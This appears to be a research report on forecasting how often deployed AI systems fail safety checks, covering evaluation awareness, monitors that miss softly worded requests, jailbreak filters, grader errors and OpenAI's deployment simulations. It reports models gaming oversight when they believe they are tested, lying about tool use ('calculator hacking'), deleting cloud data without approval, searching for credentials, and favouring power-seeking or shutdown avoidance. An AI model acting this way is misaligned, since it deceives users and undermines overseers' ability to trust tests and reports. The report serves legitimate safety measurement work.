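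Researchers can estimate how often a model fails when it does and doesn't believe it is being tested by changing that belief and keeping the task the same. Comparing cases where the model does and doesn't mention a test is a poor alternative, because the model may mention a test mostly in contrived scenarios, which could also affect its behaviour for other reasons.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports how often a marker behaviour appeared in a model organism, a model that researchers prepare to study a particular trait. Adding a statement to the system prompt that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, while a statement that it was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every set of prompts. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also test a deployed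 model. Changing the model's internal calculations worked less well than changing the prompt.

This is good evidence that a model's beliefs about testing can change what it does. But the marker isn't a safety failure, so the experiment doesn't measure the two failure rates in the formula.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that strengthening features linked to sycophancy in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, raised its evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. This does not show how that awareness affects behaviour, but it weakens the assumption that a model aware of being tested must be hiding something. As the title suggests, a sycophantic model might instead act out the misbehaviour researchers seem to be looking for, which would make a test understate its safety.

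Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, treat a model's awareness of being tested as a serious limit on test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming, in which the model reasons about being tested, from "oversight gaming", in which it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI measures both from the model's written reasoning, so it can miss awareness that the model doesn't write down.

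Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model used high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Apollo concluded that, with awareness this common, low rates of misbehaviour gave little evidence about the model's alignment either way, Transformer reports. That seems right for Apollo's tests. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra probably had fewer clues that it was being tested in this simulation, because the tasks came from real work.

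OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. His reading is plausible, but it assumes that the extra awareness improved the scores. If it had no effect on behaviour, the two models would be about equally well aligned on those tests.

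### Which effects are best measured

Of the four factors, language has the strongest evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the same requests, repeated each one ten times and found a similar pattern in a second collection. A developer can also measure the mix of languages in its own traffic and adjust a test result accordingly, though harmful requests may have a different mix from ordinary ones.

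Wording comes second. Its measured effect is much larger than that of language and appeared in three collections, again in comparisons of two versions of the same requests. Calculating a gap ratio from this effect would require a sample of real harmful requests, because the ratio depends on how many people use the blunt phrases that safeguards catch.

The evidence on familiarity is weaker because the seen and unseen prompts were different requests. Qwen3Guard's drop is too large for the small sample to explain, but it is unclear how much of it came from familiarity.

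Evaluation awareness ranks last, even though it is the only one of the four that researchers also measured in real conversations. Those measurements show how often a model recognises a test or reasons about one, but not how much more often the same safeguard fails on the same request when the model believes the user is real.

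## Whether the test covers the deployed system and how it is scored

A test with realistic prompts still predicts real-world performance poorly if it leaves out part of the deployed system or if the grader mislabels the replies. Developers often test the model, its filters and its monitors separately, then have to estimate how well they will work together.

### Why separate scores cannot be multiplied

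Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a monitor flags 95% of the 1,000. If the two failed independently, the monitor would miss 5% of the 100 answered requests, and 5 harmful answers would get through. But if the monitor flagged 99% of the refused requests and only 59% of the answered ones, it would still flag 95% overall, and 41 harmful answers would get through.

| | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
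|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 891 | 59 | 950 |
| Monitor misses | 9 | 41 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The true number is 41, eight times the prediction. The monitor's 95% is accurate, but most of its flags fall on requests that the model refuses anyway. The correct calculation is

share getting through = share the model answers × share of answered requests the monitor misses = 10% × 41% = 4.1%.

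That last share can't be calculated from the two separate scores. With a 90% refusal rate and 95% recall, anywhere from 0 to 50 harmful answers could get through.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If two layers have failure rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs, both fail at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Multiplying the two rates assumes that ρ is zero. In the example it is about 0.55.

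### Monitors that miss what the model answers

Real monitors show the same pattern. Karne (2026) sent indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests to the open model Gemma-4-31B-IT, eight times each (*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*). The model answered 340 of the indirect requests at least once, compared with 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

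The direct requests are closest to the worked example because the model refused 89% of them. The last two columns below follow from Karne's percentages.

| Monitor | Flagged, all direct requests | Flagged, answered requests only | Unflagged answers predicted by multiplying | Actual unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 35% | 16 | 46 |
| Qwen3Guard | 89% | 69% | 8 | 22 |
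| WildGuard | 88% | 73% | 9 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 74% | 39% | 18 | 43 |

Multiplying the separate scores understates the number of unflagged answers by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8. For indirect requests, the factor is only 1.1 to 1.2, because the monitors missed a large share of all requests, whether or not they were refused. The error from multiplying is therefore largest when the separate scores look good.

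The likely cause is that models and monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this by shifting Qwen3Guard's internal calculations towards those for blunt wording, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that models had answered, up from 26%. A shift learned only from harmless prompts raised the share to 96%, so the guard was reacting largely to style.

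Adding a second monitor helped little. Of 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, the best pair cut the number missed from 153 to 108. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and at that same false-positive rate, the best single monitor missed 116.

All of these monitors classified only the request. A classifier that reads the reply might do better, since a softly worded question can still produce an openly harmful answer. Karne's requests were also single messages in English.

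### Layers that fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested larger combinations on Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak refusal training. The model alone failed on 74% of harmful requests when attacked by a search program. With any one of six safeguards added, it failed on 65% to 75%. Multiplying those six rates would predict a 14% failure rate for the combination, but each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplication counts them six times. A more careful prediction, the share of requests on which all six safeguards had each failed when tested alone, was 47%. The measured failure rate with all six together was 57%.

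Testing the safeguards separately also understated how often the full system would refuse harmless prompts. The full system had a seventh safeguard, a guard model that screens prompts and replies. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, at least one of them led to a refusal for 60 of 100 harmless prompts. Together they led to refusals for 83, including 23 that were not refused with any single safeguard. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which changes what later safeguards receive.

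The researchers could not show that any two safeguards shared a particular weakness. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so even two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. The cause of shared failures matters when choosing which safeguards to combine, but a forecast has to account for those failures whatever the cause.

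### Which layer produced the refusal

Testing the whole system avoids these errors, but the total may not show which layer stopped a request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, placed one text-only guard in front of two open models and counted guard blocks and model refusals separately. The two are easy to tell apart because the guard returns a fixed message and blocked requests never reach the model.

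| What the guard reads | Guard blocks per 100 requests | Model refusals per 100 requests | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% result cannot occur in deployment, where the guard receives only what the attacker sends, but it can easily occur in a test, because some test software stores the original request next to the disguised one. Giving the guard the original request cut attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points, compared with 9 to 20 points when it was given the disguised request.

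The guard's share of refusals can overstate its share of the harm prevented, because the guard acts first and blocks some requests that the model would have refused anyway. Measuring the guard's benefit requires running the same requests without the guard.

Whether the guard or the model produces the refusals matters when a developer changes the model. On one model, an image-reading guard and a text-only guard seemed similarly safe, with 100 and 91 refusals per 100 harmful images. But the image-reading guard produced 99 of the 100 refusals, and the text-only guard produced none of the 91. On Pixtral-12B, which answers more of these requests, attack success was 60% with no guard, 2% with the image-reading guard, and 59% and 61% with two text-only guards.

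### Tests that overstate the risk

Many published jailbreak tests attack a model without the filters it would have in a product. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added filters that check both the prompt and the reply. The table shows four attacks on Mistral-7B, an open model that is easy to jailbreak.

| Attack | Success on the model alone | Got past Llama Guard | Got past OpenAI's o3 used as a filter |
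|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 98% | 13% | 5% |
| PAIR | 94% | 9% | 0% |
| TAP | 98% | 8% | 1% |
| Adaptive | 99% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns include attempts that got past the filter but produced nothing harmful, so the success rate against the whole system is no higher than the rates in those columns. If real attackers used the same AutoDAN prompts against a product with Llama Guard, the gap ratio would be at most 0.13, meaning the test of the model alone would have overstated the failure rate at least sevenfold.

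Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because PromptGuard, one of the six filters, also flagged every harmless prompt. Llama Guard's results are better evidence, since it flagged only 6% of harmless prompts, even though these covered the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones.

Most of the attacks were not designed to evade filters. This matters because in McKenzie and colleagues' STACK study, an attack aimed at the separate layers succeeded where an existing one never did. Testing the model alone probably overstates what people achieve with copied jailbreaks, but it provides little information about what an attacker who works on the complete system could achieve.

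### How graders move the score

In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), eight automated graders scored the same 1,040 replies to one type of attack, and the measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Human labellers counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. The graders all agreed on 928 replies, but the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes that the human labellers counted.

A grader can get the success rate nearly right while missing most of the successes. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 successes but wrongly counted 45 other replies as successes, so the errors largely offset each other and the measured rate was 5.6%. Changing the definition of success can matter as much as changing the grader. When one grader scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

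*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared human labels on 596 replies with those from a specialised classifier and three small general-purpose models. Its figures imply the following success rates for the same replies.

| Grader | Share of harmful replies caught | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | Reference | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 36% |
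| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 3% |

Gao recommends multiplying the measured rate by the grader's precision, the share of its "harmful" labels that are right. This works for the HarmBench classifier, bringing 53% down to 44%. For Qwen2.5-7B it leaves the rate at about 8%, because that grader's problem is the harm it misses. A fuller correction also divides by recall:

true rate ≈ measured rate × precision ÷ recall.

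Measuring a grader's precision and recall requires human labels on replies from the same test. Larger graders with better instructions would probably do better than Gao's three small models, but they make mistakes too. Timm and colleagues report that FAR.AI's automated grading agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 examples but missed 33% of the true jailbreaks in biology. If the grader missed a third of each attack's successes, an attack that worked on every biology request would score 67%, below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The misses are unlikely to be spread that evenly, but they make a count of zero universal jailbreaks in biology less reassuring.

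Grader errors can also reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based grader. Under a ChatGPT grader, the rates were 64% and 36%, which makes Haiku look more vulnerable than Sonnet.

Repeated attempts give a grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and an attack counts as successful once any reply is flagged, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing a false success. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that uses many attempts had the highest measured success rate of those compared, but the lowest after correction for precision. The same study found that graders did little better than chance on 6,642 human-labeled replies. Another grader had already flagged all of those replies as harmful,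 so they were unusually hard to judge, and the result does not apply to graders in general.

Using several graders only partly helps, because they sometimes agree on the wrong answer. A language-model grader is also not always better than simple rules. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared one with the mostly rule-based graders built into Garak, a popular tool for testing models. On the 22 types of attack where the two often disagreed, the language model was more accurate overall (89% against 72%), but Garak's graders were more accurate on four of the types. The labels used to measure accuracy came from another model, which agreed with a human on 93% of a sample.

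### When the grader refuses

A safety-trained grader may refuse to grade a harmful reply. This happened with 240 of 8,003 replies in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, and another grader judged 167 of those 240 to be successful attacks. Counting all 240 as safe would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

The most dangerous replies may therefore go uncounted. Grader refusals need their own category, and a person or a second grader should score the replies involved. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reduced the problem by using a grading model without the usual refusal training.

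### Checking the test against the deployed system

A test result applies to the configuration that produced it, and small differences can matter.

| What should match | What a difference can do |
|---|---|
| Model version | A safeguard that compares replies to altered copies of a prompt cut attack success from 76% to 54% on Vicuna. On Llama 2, another set of prompts succeeded 15% of the time without it and 17% with it (Alotaibi and Ahmed). |
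| Thresholds | A detector set to flag about 1% of general instructions flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety test (Alotaibi and Ahmed). |
| System prompt | An instruction encouraging refusal raised refusals of harmless prompts from 8% to 39%, with almost no effect on the search program's success (Alotaibi and Ahmed). |
| Tools and surrounding software | Software that splits a task into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on a sycophancy test by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 (*Safety Under Scaffolding*). |
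| Filters | When one attack targeted GPT-4o, 39% of attempts got past OpenAI's moderation filter but only 3% got past Llama Guard (Xin and colleagues). |

*Safety Under Scaffolding* tested six models on four safety tests and found that surrounding software that splits tasks lowered the average score by 7.3 points. This was partly because the software removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so some of the drop reflects a change in the test rather than in the models' safety. Two other kinds of surrounding software changed the average score by less than two points, although averages can hide larger differences between individual models or tests.

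The test also has to cover the same kinds of request as the prediction. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests, which developers had put extra work into guarding against, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

If any part of the system changes after the test, as the classifiers did before Anthropic's public demo, the developer should rerun the test or treat the old result as evidence about a different system.

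To get results for each layer and for the whole, a developer can send the same requests through the system three ways:

1. **Model alone.** Record which requests it answers and which answers are harmful.
2. **Filters and monitors without blocking.** Record each one's decision on every request and reply, including requests that the model refuses.
3. **Complete system with blocking on.** Record what reaches the user and which layer stopped the rest.

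Comparing the records request by request produces a table like the one in the worked example. Harmless requests should go through the same three runs to measure wrongful refusals. Attackers should also target the complete system.

Outside testers need special access for this. OpenAI gave the UK's AISI prototypes of its biological safeguards, along with versions of its models that lacked some of the usual protections. It also switched off selected safeguards so that testers could probe parts of the system separately. Results from a prototype still need to be confirmed on the released version.

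The sample has to include enough requests that the model answers to measure the monitor's recall on them. In the worked example, the monitor's 59% recall comes from only 100 answered requests, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 68%. If the model refused 99% of requests, a test of 1,000 would leave only ten for measuring the monitor. The developer would then need many more requests, or a separate set chosen because the model answers them. The developer can use the separate set to measure the monitor's recall on those requests, but still has to use the original sample to estimate the share of requests that the model answers.

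## Forecasting failure rates on ordinary traffic

A developer can avoid many of these mismatches by testing a new model on conversations that people have already had with the old one. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. The test produces a failure rate that the developer can compare with the rate after release. Williams and colleagues made that comparison for several GPT-5-series models. They used the same graders before and after release, so their results provide the gap ratios that were unavailable for the misuse cases.

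### The procedure

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace model Y with model X.

1. It picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y and keeps each conversation up to and including that message.
2. X writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the grading instructions for each kind, and uses the share of replies that fail as its forecast.
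5. After releasing X, it runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

If OpenAI could adjust the grading instructions after release, it could make almost any forecast look right.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. Simulating more replies would also require generating the user's messages between them, and preliminary experiments with several turns showed no meaningful improvement.

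In symbols, the forecast for failure category *c* is

r<sub>c</sub>(X → Y) = failing replies ÷ regenerated replies.

The arrow runs from the model that writes the replies to the model whose conversations supply the prompts. After release, r<sub>c</sub>(X) is the share of X's real replies that fail. The multiplicative error is the larger of these two rates divided by the smaller:

error = max[r<sub>c</sub>(X → Y) ÷ r<sub>c</sub>(X), r<sub>c</sub>(X) ÷ r<sub>c</sub>(X → Y)].

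The gap ratio, here r<sub>c</sub>(X) ÷ r<sub>c</sub>(X → Y), shows whether the forecast was too high or too low, but this error doesn't.

### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe replies about self-harm, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

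The researchers forecast failure rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the forecasts for the first two models were retrospective. They registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore blind, though the final versions did not exist when OpenAI decided to release the model.

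The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used the hard prompts from OpenAI's system cards, which are real prompts that had made earlier models fail. The other assumed each failure would be as common as it was with the previous model.

### Predicting the direction of change

In the disallowed-content categories that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

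Part of the difference comes from the hard prompts about extremism, which produced no failures in any of the four models. They therefore predicted no change all three times, and the researchers counted this as wrong. Without those cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. But the hard prompts couldn't register any change in extremist content, which rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and that is a real weakness.

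The 92% figure is also hard to use before a release, because a developer learns only afterward which rates have changed by a factor of 1.5.

### Predicting the rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models). Most forecasts fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. The table shows nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

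| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
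| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Of the 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of 2, and four more were within a factor of 5.

However, the nine simulation forecasts for GPT-5.4 that missed by more than a factor of 1.5 were all too low, making the model look safer than it was. A symmetric measure of error does not show this pattern.

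The simulation predicted failure rates more accurately than the hard prompts did. The researchers converted hard-prompt scores into rates by fitting a line, on logarithmic scales, to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts, so this method predicted 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. The simulation was closer in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't say this confirms their hypothesis, because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the real rates.

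### The assumption that nothing changes

The simulation did not beat the simplest method. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that it would forecast GPT-5.4's failures better than GPT-5.2's rates did. They scored each forecast *p* by how improbable it made the real result of *K* failures in *N* replies:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N.

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.6567). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The April version of the analysis had a typo that made the simple method look worse (74 instead of 267.7 for fabricated facts), but even with that error, p was 0.20.

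The published rates support the same conclusion. A forecast of no change would have had a median error of about 1.5, the same as the simulation's, and a largest error of about 5, compared with 21 for the simulation.

The average score depends heavily on a few common failures. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have the better average, and if lying about tools were excluded, it would be much further behind. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is some evidence that it detects large changes, which matter most for a release decision. It also adds errors of its own where rates have changed little.

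### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web, appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI had no category for it at the time. When the researchers later simulated the GPT-5.1 launch, their automated audit found the behaviour, so the audit would probably have caught it before release. This is only one example, and an easy one, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study.

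The study's worst forecast was for the same behaviour. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, down from 11.0 with GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 35.2. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it was getting worse. A few clear examples are enough to identify a new failure, but forecasting its rate requires the simulation to trigger it as often as real use does.

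The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. A behaviour that occurred 2.86 times per 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers therefore concluded that GPT-5.4 had probably introduced no new misaligned behaviour that common. They assumed that the audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times, but its success with calculator hacking is weak support for that assumption.

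### Simulated environment or changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. Once GPT-5.4 had conversations of its own, the researchers could separate these causes by regenerating its replies to them:

r(5.4) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.2)].

The left side is the gap ratio. The first bracket compares real and simulated replies by the same model to the same kind of traffic, so it measures the error from the environment. The second compares two simulations that differ only in whose conversations the prompts come from, so it measures the error from changed traffic.

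The two errors can offset each other, so a forecast can be accurate even when both of its components are poor. For example, if the simulated environment halves the failure rate but the old conversations provoke failures 1.5 times as often as the new ones, the gap ratio is 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its software but can't control what people will ask. A developer can also measure the environment error before a release by simulating the old model on its own conversations and comparing the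 simulated failure rates with the real ones.

Traffic also changes while a model is in use. For the typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. This suggests that it is better to sample the most recent conversations, though OpenAI also changed system prompts during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

### Simulating tools

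Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model with access to live systems might also delete data or leak secrets during the test. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model four aids: the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own sessions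 also gave failure rates similar to the real ones.

Later versions have been somewhat less convincing. Simulated sessions won 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The judge in both cases was GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than the original judge, so the simulations may be as realistic as before and the new judge better at spotting them.

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, only a little above chance.

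Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. OpenAI's graders use that reasoning to detect deception, and without it the average error for misaligned behaviour on WildChat rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though chance could explain the increase. These are respectable results for conversations that were at least a year old. But WildChat's users were talking to earlier OpenAI models, so forecasts based on it may be less accurate for other developers' products. The study also didn't test public data for agents.

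### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of failure rates before releases, but has checked few of them. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that about 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break the harassment policy. It warned of significant biases in some estimates and expected lower rates in the real product, where other safeguards also act.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed its simulation too much. The harassment forecast fell from 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no significant difference between the two models in this category, so most of the drop probably comes from the change in measurement. Freezing the graders is meant to prevent this problem.

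For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5 rather than with GPT-5.5's real failure rates. If the simulation halves both models' failure rates, the ratio between them is still right. OpenAI predicted that the new model would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health than GPT-5.5. It used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

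OpenAI also checked the environment by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because an earlier version underestimated that behaviour by a factor of 21.

OpenAI roughly checked one forecast against real use. The simulation of coding work inside OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval. When employees used the model, OpenAI saw "increases of similar magnitude", but it did not give the figures needed to calculate the forecast's error.

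In a simulation, OpenAI found about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol (34 compared with 73), but more flags for searching for credentials. The lower total therefore hides at least one change for the worse.

### Failures too rare for the sample

A simulation can only find failures that occur in its sample. If a failure has probability *p* per conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* conversations is

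1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of finding at least one case, and a 95% chance would take about 30 million. Yet a product that handles a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose the one-in-10-million failure occurs only in the 1% of conversations about weapons. Among those conversations the failure happens once in 100,000, so a million of them would contain about ten cases. Dividing the measured rate by 100 gives the rate for all traffic. The method misses failures in the other 99%, so it works only if the developer already knows roughly which conversations are risky.

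### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that did not appear in testing. A model that refuses a request 99 times may comply on the hundredth, so they consider each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A developer can measure this probability for a small set of prompts and then estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

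The method first converts each prompt's elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

A higher probability gives a higher score. The key assumption is that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in *n* exceeds then follows from setting the share to 1/n:

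ψ(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a.

Converting this back into a probability Q(n) gives a power law:

−log Q(n) = C × n<sup>1/a</sup>, where C = e<sup>b/a</sup>.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log Q by the same fraction. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. In natural logarithms, −log Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 prompts, bring it to 3.89, so the worst prompt should produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

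The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values drawn from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with the way language models improve with more training. They also assume that the test prompts come from the same source as later prompts, and that the ten highest scores are far enough into the tail for the line to hold.

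They tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast results for 10,000 or more. The table shows the average error as a factor, calculated on a logarithmic scale. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

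| Forecast | Average error, Jones and colleagues' method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | About 50 | About 240 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one reply per prompt | About 20 | About 330 |

The average error of 50 is poor, but a minority of very bad forecasts pulls it up. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases, and in 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the worst prompt's probability only 34% of the time, so it tended to overestimate it, unlike OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4.

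Small risks add up over many prompts, as they do in long conversations, so the chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one.

Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one exact harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated 100 to 500 full replies per prompt and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts' average error for the worst prompt was about 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that it would be no worse than the worst test prompt. These forecasts extended to only 10,000 prompts, and a reply can contain the keyword without being useful to an attacker.

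The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. A developer needs a forecast when no test prompt has made the misaligned answer the more likely one. On those questions, the error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

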